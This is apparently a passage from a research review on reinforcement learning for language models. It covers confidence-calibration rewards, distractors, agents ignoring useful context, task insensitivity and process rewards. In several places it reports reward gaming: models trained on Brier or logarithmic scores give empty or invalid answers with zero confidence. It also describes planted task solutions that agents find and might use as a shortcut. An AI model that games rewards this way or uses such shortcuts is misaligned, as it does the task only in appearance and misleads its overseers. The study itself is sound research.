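Most of the improvement in ECE on similar problems comes from higher accuracy. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy. After RLVR, the first model in the table was right 63.0% of the time on HotpotQA, and its ECE was 0.37. On other problems it was right 53.9% of the time, and its ECE was 0.46. Both values are what constant certainty would produce, so the model's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

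Some of the increase in ECE on other problems may come from how researchers asked for confidence. Damani and colleagues prompted the base model to state its confidence along with the answer, but for the RLVR model they got it by adding a sentence to the end of the finished response. When they instead asked the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on other problems was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. The increase for Lee and Lee's Qwen3-8B, from 0.34 to 0.48, is harder to attribute to wording alone, because accuracy on those problems also fell, from 51.4% to 47.2%.

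### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is correctness minus the Brier score for that answer:

$$r = a-(q-a)^2$$

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating a confidence of *q* = 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while *q* = 1 earns 0.20 and *q* = 0 earns nothing. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so calibration doesn't reduce accuracy at the optimum.

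In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) give another explanation of why this works. They start from a quiz format that Kalai and colleagues suggested, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above the threshold *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Stating a confidence of *q* amounts to agreeing to answer in every quiz whose threshold is below *q*. Averaging the score over quizzes, with low thresholds more common than high ones (a density of $2(1-t)$), gives exactly the RLCR reward.

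Damani and colleagues removed zero, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each HotpotQA training question, so that the model would sometimes have reason to express doubt. They trained on 20,000 of these questions without a KL penalty. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE | AUROC |
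| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and more than half of it on six other datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. After training on mathematics, RLCR models also had lower expected calibration error than RLVR models, at 0.10 versus 0.26 on mathematics and 0.25 versus 0.49 elsewhere.

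Most of the improvement in calibration on HotpotQA came from the reward rather than from extra reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model for such reasoning lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without it.

The RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar problems is still large. It also gave high confidence to contradictory answers on those problems. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, the total often exceeded 1, though by less than with RLVR.

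### When wrong answers pay

The correctness term in RLCR is essential. Under the Brier score alone, an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns at most −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 earns the maximum of 0. When Damani and colleagues continued training an RLVR model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect.

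The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score adds log *q* to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, it is proper, meaning that for any given answer the best *q* is the true probability. But it punishes uncertainty more heavily, even when the model reports it accurately. With the correctness term included, an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns

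$$0.6+0.6\log 0.6+0.4\log 0.4\approx-0.07$$

so a deliberately wrong answer, which earns 0, is better. Honest answers pay only when their chance of being right is above about 65%.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, an invalid option, with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic reward, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, with an accuracy of 0 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.00. Under the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic reward did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%.

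Tan and colleagues did find the problem on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on mathematics problems and, in separate runs, on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some sources. They then measured HotpotQA accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 0.317 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
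| Brier only | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 66.8% | 0.024 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 67.1% | 0.039 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 63.4% | 0.083 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier term leaves no expected benefit from answering honestly when the chance of being right is below 50%. On HotpotQA, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, as one would expect if it stopped attempting questions it was unlikely to get right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did no visible harm on the mathematics problems in the table, but it reduced accuracy to almost zero on a harder mathematics dataset.

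Logarithmic scoring can be used without much loss of accuracy. When Tan and colleagues scaled the logarithmic term down to about a fifth and kept confidence slightly away from 0 and 1, accuracy on all their datasets stayed close to that of the correctness-only reward.

### Training confidence separately

RLCR doesn't reduce accuracy at its optimum, but some later experiments found that it lowers accuracy in practice. Ma and colleagues explain this as a conflict between accuracy and calibration. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by producing fewer of its confident responses. If those responses are right more often than the others, accuracy falls. This argument treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, so it omits the possibility that the model closes the gap between them by being right more often. It also describes individual training steps, so it doesn't contradict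 Damani and colleagues' result about the optimum.

Studies disagree about how much accuracy is lost. In Ma and colleagues' own experiment, RLCR averaged 56.5% accuracy and GRPO 60.4%. But GRPO averaged only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, as it did under RLCR, so most of the difference may come from the prompt. Lee and Lee found a loss of only 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B but 7.4 points for a Llama model.

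Ma and colleagues' alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives the reasoning and answer tokens the usual correctness reward but rewards the confidence tokens separately. Their penalty is the distance between the stated confidence and a target, which mixes the rollout's own result with its group's average accuracy. If two of eight rollouts are right and the two parts of the mix are weighted equally, the target is 0.625 for the right rollouts and 0.125 for the wrong ones. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. Without separate rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

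Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's penalty is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With a half-and-half mix, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A stated confidence of 0.8 gives the smallest average distance from these targets, so the penalty would reward overconfidence.

Fan and colleagues tested DCPO on the same model, also with mathematics training, and found an ECE of 0.217. That was worse than plain GRPO's 0.199 and RLCR's 0.159. Their own method, CREDO, doesn't ask the model to write a number at all. It reserves two tokens, *H* and *L*, and reads the confidence from their probabilities at a fixed place in the response:

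$$c=\frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)}$$

When a model writes its confidence as a number, that number is randomly sampled. If the model writes 0.5 half the time and 0.7 the other half for an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct, its average squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.6. Written numbers also cluster on a few values. CREDO avoids both problems, and training can adjust *c* directly instead of rewarding whichever numbers the model samples.

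After training on code, CREDO had an expected calibration error of 0.117 on mathematics, compared with 0.170 for RLCR and 0.335 for GRPO. When trained and tested on mathematics, CREDO was correct on 98.6% of the answers in its more confident half, compared with 95.2% for RLCR and 92.7% for GRPO.

In RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's method, the model still writes its confidence as a number, but it gives separate scores for its reasoning and its answer. The method adds two penalties to the RLCR reward. One applies when the answer is right and grows with the difference between the two scores. The other applies when the answer is wrong and grows with the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. If both penalties have a weight of 1, an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns the most reward when the model's stated confidence in it is about 0.48 rather than 0.6.

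Pushing models towards caution may help on unfamiliar problems, where they tend to be too confident. On such problems, Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17 with RL-ARC and 0.22 with RLCR, and its accuracy was slightly higher with RL-ARC. On mathematics, the Llama model's accuracy was 59.5% with RLVR but 52.1% with RLCR, and RL-ARC recovered most of that loss, reaching 56.7%.

### Whether the outcome reward is to blame

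Lochab and colleagues proved that when whole responses are rewarded for correctness, any policy whose responses are all correct is optimal, however varied they are. Ma and colleagues' claim that, without an entropy term, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response is therefore too strong. They call overconfidence a structural consequence of this kind of reward, but concentrating on one response would not determine what number the model writes as its confidence.

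Tan and colleagues' mathematics runs offer a more direct test, because only the reward differed. Their reported accuracies and calibration gaps imply these averages:

| | Easy: accuracy | Easy: stated confidence | Hard: accuracy | Hard: stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement | 44.9% | 97.1% | 8.2% | 93.2% |
| Correctness only | 95.4% | 99.5% | 32.3% | 98.7% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 95.3% | 86.1% | 31.2% | 50.5% |

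The model was extremely overconfident before reinforcement began. Training with the correctness reward made it much more accurate but left it almost equally certain about easy and hard problems, and AUROC over the whole test set fell from 0.60 to 0.53. RLCR used the same checker, which returned only 1 or 0 for the final answer, and reached nearly the same accuracy with far better calibration. Models therefore overstate their confidence mainly because the reward leaves confidence out. Checking only final answers provides enough information to train calibration, at least on familiar kinds of problems.

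GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards may contribute to overconfidence. Tan and colleagues left that step out because Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had found that it biases confidence. The model that Tan and colleagues rewarded only for correctness was still overconfident, so the step cannot be the whole cause.

Rewarding a model's stated confidence does not necessarily change its token probabilities or the agreement across its samples, because both depend on how narrowly the policy spreads its probability. Jin and colleagues weakened training's effect on token probability by raising entropy, without asking the model to state its confidence.

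Narrowing may also make stated confidence harder to repair. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with RLVR and used the Brier score to train only its uncertainty analysis and stated confidence. On HotpotQA, ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 when the model learned accuracy and calibration together. They suspect that the entropy lost during RLVR made the model a poor starting point, but they did not test this separately.

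## Whether trained models ignore context that looks irrelevant

A model can also be confidently wrong because it never used some of the information in its prompt. People who worry about this tend to treat three different behaviours as one. For example, a developer might ask a model to fix a failing test in a software project. The project's files also contain a long changelog for an unrelated module, a note that the failure comes from an outdated library, and a customer's password that someone saved by mistake.

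- Resisting a distractor. The changelog has no bearing on the repair, and the model should leave it alone.
- Using an unobvious clue. The note would save a lot of work, but nothing in the request points to it.
- Reporting an unrequested finding. The password doesn't affect the repair, but the developer would want to know about it.

Resisting distractors is usually desirable, and a model can be good at it while failing at the other two.

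### What a reward for the answer teaches

Let *q* be the share of rollouts in which the policy uses some item in the prompt. Its accuracy is $a_1$ when it uses the item and $a_0$ when it doesn't, so the average reward is $J = q a_1 + (1-q) a_0$. If a single adjustable score *s* determines *q* through $q = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, then

$$\frac{dJ}{ds} = q(1-q)(a_1-a_0)$$

A positive slope means that training makes use of the item more common. With made-up accuracies:

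| Item | Accuracy if used | Accuracy if ignored | Slope at *q* = 50% | Slope at *q* = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distractor | 30% | 50% | −0.05 | −0.002 |
| Unrequested finding | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Unobvious clue | 90% | 50% | +0.10 | +0.004 |

An outcome reward therefore trains a model to resist distractors that cause errors. It does not reward the model for mentioning a finding that leaves the answer unchanged. It does reinforce the use of a helpful clue, but only weakly if the model rarely uses that clue, just as it only weakly reinforces a rare correct solution.

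This argument considers one score in isolation. A slope of zero means that the reward doesn't directly push a behaviour either way, but updates from other prompts can still change it, in a direction the formula can't predict. The formula also doesn't imply that outcome rewards are worse than imitation, which likewise gives a model no reason to report a password if the examples never do so. Where a clue regularly determines the answer, outcome reward should teach the model to use it, as GRPO seemed to do in Zhai and colleagues' experiment with dependent searches.

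### Distractors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems from graphs of related quantities and added distractors, which are quantities the solution doesn't need. Two models from 2025 did worse with more distractors. On problems with five reasoning steps, GPT-4.1 got every step right 26% of the time with one distractor and 2% with fifteen, while Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% to 19%. The experiment didn't test the effect of reinforcement.

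Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in the Noise*. They trained three models with GRPO on prompts that often contained distractors, and used a judge model to check whether each answer was correct. In a second set of runs, they added a reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information into a marked part of the response. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks when each question came with a "hard negative", a misleading text written to look useful.

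| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | With evidence reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Lee and colleagues also tried random documents and random chat histories as distractors. Outcome reward alone raised the average score in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor. They still list it among the methods that fail to ensure robustness, which is fair for the largest model because its gains were all below one point. The Llama model's jump is smaller than it looks, because they use the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest score, and most of the rise comes from one tool-use benchmark going from 0.8 to 6.3. Some of the gains may also reflect better problem-solving in general rather than better resistance to distractors. Still, if outcome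 reward made models more distractible, one would expect these scores to fall.

A model trained only on clean questions gets no practice at ignoring irrelevant context. In *Large Language Models Reasoning Abilities Under Non-Ideal Conditions After RL-Fine-Tuning*, Tian, Blaschko and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO and then tested them on mathematics questions with and without noise. Small distractors inside the question, such as an extra symbol, lowered accuracy on one test from 69.6% to 60.7% for a Mistral model and from 56.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-14B. An unrelated passage before the question, such as a weather report, barely changed the Qwen model's accuracy but lowered Mistral's by 2.7 points on one test and 8.7 on another. The researchers didn't test the models on the noisy questions before reinforcement, so we can't tell from these drops whether GRPO made the models more or less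 sensitive to noise.

### Clues that agents find and ignore

The best evidence on unobvious clues comes from *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), although the clues it tested were very obvious. The researchers placed complete solutions in the environments of AI agents and recorded whether the solution appeared in the output of the agent's commands and whether the agent then opened or ran it. In two benchmarks, the solution was a file in the working directory. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and calendars, it was a command documented as returning the complete solution to the task.

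| Model | Terminal tasks: saw it, used it | Software repairs: saw it, used it | AppWorld: saw it, used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2%, 37.1% | 98.2%, 17.4% | 97.5%, 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6%, 49.9% | 53.4%, 5.9% | 100%, 0.3% |
| Command A, fine-tuned | 79.7%, 50.3% | 93.9%, 14.8% | 90.8%, 6.3% |

An agent might ignore such a file because using it would be cheating, or because it looks like a trap. To check, Engländer and colleagues had a judge model read the reasoning that followed each ignored discovery for gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7. The judge found no cases in which the agent suspected a trap, and the agent stated a preference for its own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. On software repairs, the reasoning did not mention the solution in more than 96% of these cases. On terminal tasks, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it about half the time and usually carried on regardless.

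The agents could use the solutions when something prompted them to. When the file first appeared, a message asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect on its observations raised its use of the solutions on terminal tasks from 37% to 53%. Use also rose with reasoning effort, from 11% at the low setting to 37% at the high one. Changing the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 had a negligible effect. Choosing tokens more randomly evidently doesn't make an agent notice more of its surroundings, which is a good reason to treat neglected context as a separate problem from low entropy.

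The effect of training is less clear. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A with rejection sampling, which resembles outcome reward because the model learns to imitate only successful attempts. On AppWorld, a model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks used the planted solution at least once in ten attempts on 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for a model fine-tuned on a broader range of terminal tasks. The AppWorld model was also more accurate on a single attempt, with 44.2% against 34.5%. But training on the tested domain doesn't always reduce use of the solution. On software repairs, the model trained on them used it in 21.5% of attempts, compared with 14.8% for the terminal-task model.

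Engländer and colleagues suspect that reinforcement strengthens an agent's habit of looking only for what it expects to find, but they didn't test this. Their comparisons vary the training tasks but not the training method. They also couldn't measure the habit before post-training, because a base model can't operate as an agent.

### Losing track of the task itself

Agents can neglect even obviously relevant parts of the prompt. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took partly completed episodes from three simulated environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx". Although the instructions explicitly allowed the model to ask for clarification, GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81% of responses in ALFWorld (household chores), 37% in ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and 95% in WebShop (online shopping). It acted more often when the situation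 suggested an obvious next step, such as buying a product after choosing all its options.

Liu and colleagues tested how training affects this by keeping the situation fixed and replacing the task with a different, complete one for which the originally recorded action was wrong. For example, if the old task was to buy the blue version of a product and the new one is to buy the red version, choosing blue counts as persistence. They tested Qwen3-4B before training, after 800 updates of imitation, and after 200 updates of GRPO. In a further GRPO run, they copied some of the failed responses, paired each copy with a similar but different task, and trained the model to make the response less likely for that task as well. The table shows how often the model persisted with the wrong action.

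| Environment | Before | Imitation | GRPO | GRPO with altered tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.5% | 8.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% | 28.4% |

Ordinary GRPO increased persistence in all three environments, and imitation did so in two. Across seven models, imitation increased it in 20 of 21 cases, so the effect is not specific to reinforcement. GRPO had a worse effect than imitation in WebShop and a milder one elsewhere, but the two methods used different numbers of updates and different data, so the table doesn't show which method is worse.

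GRPO has this effect even though an agent that buys the wrong colour should lose its reward. A likely reason is that in ordinary training the history already reflects the task. An agent that has read "blue" and gone to the blue product can continue without checking the description again, and checking rarely changes the result, so $a_1$ and $a_0$ in the formula above are nearly equal for rereading the task. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for imitation, where a model can predict the demonstrated action either by checking the task or by continuing a familiar sequence. The altered tasks break this link between the history and the task, and they also raised success on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, from 46.7% to 59.4% in ALFWorld and by about four points in each of the other two.

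Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that restated the task before every action, but persistence still rose during training. In one response, the model correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

### Why attention is weak evidence

Liu and colleagues also measured attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens. At each position, an attention head computes

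$$\sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is a vector of information from token *k* and the weights $\alpha_k$ are positive and sum to 1. During imitation training, the average weight on the task description fell overall in the seven models, and the weight on the current observation rose. GRPO on Qwen3-4B ended with the same pattern in all three environments.

These weights are poor evidence that the model has stopped using the task. As Liu and colleagues point out, later tokens may already carry the information, so the model can use it without attending to the original words. A token's contribution also depends on the length of $v_k$, so a token with a weight of 0.01 and a vector of length 50 contributes more than one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1. An average over all heads and layers can also hide a single head through which the model uses the task. Replacing the task and checking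 whether the action changes avoids these problems, so the persistence results are stronger evidence than the attention curves.

The same caution applies to models that reason about images. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* that attention to the image declines steeply as a response gets longer, which they call visual forgetting. Some decline would occur even if the model's preference for image or text didn't change. If a model gave every token equal attention, the share going to an image of 1,000 tokens would fall from 91% to 50% as the text grew from 100 to 1,000 tokens.

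Their better evidence comes from interventions. Showing the model the image again at intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, and stopping the reasoning early corrected some answers that full reasoning got wrong. In one reinforcement-trained model, misreadings of the image accounted for 55% of errors and faulty logic for 33%. But this forgetting happens within one response, so it doesn't show that the model used images better before reinforcement.

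### Findings that nobody asked for

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), Shin tests whether a narrow request keeps a model from reporting a danger. The name comes from inattentional blindness, which can make people counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit. Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios in text, each describing a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. One instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule and another for all clinically significant findings. Two judge models decided whether each response reported the dangerous finding.

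| Model | Reported under the narrow instruction | Gap from the open instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0.92 |

With the open instruction, the models reported nearly every dangerous finding, so they were able to recognize them. When a third instruction told them to report only the nodule, none of the four ever mentioned the dangerous finding, but that mostly shows that the models follow instructions. The results from the request for a detailed work-up are more worrying because that request doesn't forbid mentioning anything.

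The experiment can't show whether a model noticed the danger and left it out or never considered it. Answer length may be a hint, because in a related test, answers to a single narrow question averaged 189 characters and almost never reported the danger, while answers to the open request averaged 1,770 characters. When Shin added two more questions about the nodule, Claude Haiku 4.5's reporting rate rose from 0% to 88%, while the OpenAI models' rate stayed at 0%.

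Shin then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a critic, giving it the original descriptions and 24 of GPT-4o mini's narrow reports, none of which mentioned the danger. Its instruction was to flag any critical finding that the report had left out. It flagged the missing danger in all 24 cases, and raised three false alerts on 24 matched scenarios with no such danger. In the main experiment, Sonnet 4.6 reported only 48% of the dangers under the narrow instruction, so catching the omissions seems to depend more on what the model is asked to do than on having a better model.

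These results can't show that outcome reward is responsible, since Shin varied the prompt, not the models' training. Differences between models don't help much either. GPT-5, a reasoning model, reported none of the dangers in its valid responses to narrow prompts, though only nine of these could be paired with a response to an open prompt. GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released before its reasoning models, did almost as badly. Claude Opus 4.8 reported between 83% and 96% of the dangers under instructions that narrowed its task, including one that explicitly forbade mentioning anything else. Shin conjectures that companies differ in how much weight they give during training to following instructions and to reporting dangers. The companies could check this, but outsiders can't infer it from the responses.

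### Rewards for finding the evidence

Some researchers reward a model for identifying the passages it needs. The case for doing so is strongest when an answer depends on several passages at once. Suppose a question needs four, the model selects each independently with probability 0.2, and it answers correctly only when it has all four. The slope for selecting one of them is

$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^3 = 0.00128$$

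because that passage helps only if the other three are already there. All eight rollouts in a group would fail 98.7% of the time. An extra reward of 0.25 for each needed passage adds 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.04, which makes the slope about 32 times as large. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, prove a general version of this result.

In these experiments, the model lists the passages it will rely on before it answers. The extra reward depends on the list's F-score, which combines recall (the share of needed passages that are listed) and precision (the share of listed passages that are needed). The model receives most of this reward only if its answer is correct. With an outcome reward alone, recall soon stopped improving during training. With the extra reward, recall kept rising, and the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on RULER-QA, a test of question answering over long documents,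 rose from 73.2 to 88.9. So the outcome reward alone failed to teach the model to find more of the evidence, which is different from teaching it to ignore evidence it had used before.

Rewarding a model for consulting a document does not necessarily make it cite irrelevant passages more often. *LongR* (2026) trained a model with such a reward and tested it on finding one relevant passage hidden in a long text. The model cited distractors about as often as a model trained on outcomes alone.

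The reward in *LongRLVR* could still discourage models from attending to anything the question doesn't ask about. Its F-score weights recall more heavily than precision, but extra passages lower the score. If a question needs two passages and the model lists exactly those, the score is 1. If the model adds a third because it contains an important warning, precision falls to 2/3 and the score to 0.91. The warning counts as an error because the training data labels only the passages the question needs.

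Tian and colleagues stop a model at 20 points in its reasoning about an image and ask whether a statement about the image is true. Correct judgements earn an extra reward if the final answer is also correct. Their model averaged 63.1% on four general benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for the best earlier model of the same size. With no checks, the method is ordinary GRPO, and accuracy rose as checks were added. Early in training, the model's judgements of the statements became sharply worse before they improved. Tian and colleagues suggest that the rewards for accuracy and format dominated at first and led the model to disregard the image. Another model wrote the statements from the image without seeing the question, so some of them presumably concern details that look irrelevant. Of these rewards, this one is therefore the closest to rewarding attention to context that isn't obviously relevant,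 but the benchmarks still test only what the question asks about.

### An experiment that would settle it

We found no experiment that trains one copy of a model with an outcome reward and another copy with a different reward, then compares how the two use clues that aren't obvious or report findings they weren't asked for. Such an experiment is feasible with existing methods.

Researchers would vary only the reward and the training problems. The three rewards would be an outcome reward, a coin-flip reward as a control, and an outcome reward plus credit for using helpful clues. To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the problems, researchers would need to test each reward on two sets of training problems, one in which the additional files never matter and one in which they decide the answer in, say, a fifth of cases.

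The test tasks would come in four versions: with no extra file, with a helpful note, with an unhelpful note of the same length and style, and with a serious problem unrelated to the request. The note should be something the agent is allowed to use, unlike a leaked solution. Researchers would record whether each agent saw the file, how much the helpful note raised its success rate, and how much the unhelpful one lowered it. They would also measure how often agents reported the serious problem under narrow and open instructions, both before training and at several points during it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often agents use the helpful note, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 385 independent tasks per model. They would also need to repeat each run with several random seeds.

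If models used clues less after training with outcome reward on both sets of problems, but not in the coin-flip runs, the reward itself would be the likely cause. If the drop appeared only where additional files never mattered, that would point to the training problems, and developers could fix it by changing the data while still checking only final answers. If the coin-flip runs showed the same drop, the cause would be the algorithm. If no runs showed a drop, the neglect that Engländer and colleagues found would probably come from an earlier stage, such as imitation.

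## Rewarding the reasoning steps as well as the answer

A process reward is a reward for an individual reasoning step, such as extra credit for finding the right passages. Process rewards appeal to people who worry about narrowing because a rollout with a wrong answer can still earn reward for its good steps. These rewards usually come from a process reward model, or step scorer, which is a second language model that reads a partial solution and rates its latest step.

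### Three ways to score a step

People can label the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a model's solution to a GSM8K problem next to a reference solution and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers counted the steps before the mistake as correct and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect, which gave them 9,856 usable step labels.

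Sampling can replace annotators in scoring reasoning steps. The policy completes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the step's score. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on training models to check proofs, gives Math-Shepherd (2023) as an example. The method needs only final answers, so it requires computing time instead of paid annotation.

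Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward should measure progress. If $Q_h$ is the chance of a right answer after step *h*, the reward for that step is

$$A_h = Q_h - Q_{h-1}$$

Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time. In one rollout it restates the problem, sets up the right equation, drops a minus sign, simplifies, and then writes a wrong answer. Its chances of success after each of the first four steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The outcome reward is 0 and the average reward is 0.5, so every step gets an advantage of −0.5 before scaling.

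| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Outcome advantage | Human label | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.5 | −0.5 | Correct | 0 |
| 2. Sets up the equation | 0.6 | −0.5 | Correct | +0.1 |
| 3. Drops a minus sign | 0.2 | −0.5 | Incorrect | −0.4 |
| 4. Simplifies | 0.2 | −0.5 | Incorrect | 0 |
| Writes a wrong answer | 0 | −0.5 | Incorrect | −0.2 |

The outcome reward penalizes the good equation in step 2 as much as the lost minus sign in step 3. The progress reward reinforces step 2 and puts most of the penalty on step 3. If the policy had later corrected the mistake and reached the right answer, the outcome reward would have reinforced all four steps, including the mistake, but step 3 would still have a progress score of −0.4.

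A low chance of success doesn't prove that a step is wrong. If step 3 had begun a valid geometric argument that this policy rarely finishes, sampling would give it the same 0.2, although an annotator could mark it correct. Scores based on sampling can therefore penalize the same rare approaches that narrowing puts at risk.

The progress scores in the table add up to −0.5, the same as the outcome advantage. They attribute the failure to individual steps more precisely, but they don't introduce a new goal. Setlur and colleagues point out that if progress is measured by the policy's own chances of success, adding it to the outcome reward gives the same policy gradient as the outcome reward alone. They therefore measure progress with a different policy, the prover, which completes the solutions from each step.

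One prover they recommend draws *K* completions from the original policy and keeps the best. If the checker is perfect, its chance of success equals the original policy's pass@*K*. On a hard problem, a good step might raise the original policy's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.05. A best-of-4 prover's chance would rise from 0.08 to 0.19, giving the step more than three times as much credit as the original policy would. With a best-of-32 prover, however, the dropped minus sign in the table would lower the chance only from almost 1 to 0.9992. When a prover succeeds after almost any step, its chance of success changes too little to separate good steps from bad ones.

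### What the early experiments found

Uesato and colleagues compared rewards for training a model with 70 billion parameters. They used expert iteration, a reinforcement method that searches for good solutions and then trains the model to imitate them. They selected solutions that had a correct final answer, a high score from an outcome scorer, or a high score from a step scorer trained on the human labels. The outcome scorer learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. For the results in the table, a scorer also chose the final response from 96 samples.

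| Starting point | What reinforcement rewarded | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five examples in the prompt | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | Outcome scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

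Once the model had learned from human solutions, the choice of reward hardly affected how often its reasoning was flawed. Even the larger differences are uncertain, since the 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both raters must find an error and rises to 22.8% if one is enough. The outcome scorer also worked much like a step scorer, matching the human step labels 85% of the time but the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

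Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected far more human labels, about 800,000, and reported that their system solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems. They used the step scores to select answers from many samples, not to train the solver, although people often cite the result as evidence for training with process rewards. Selection benefits from varied samples, but the result doesn't show what happens to that variety when a policy trains on the scores.

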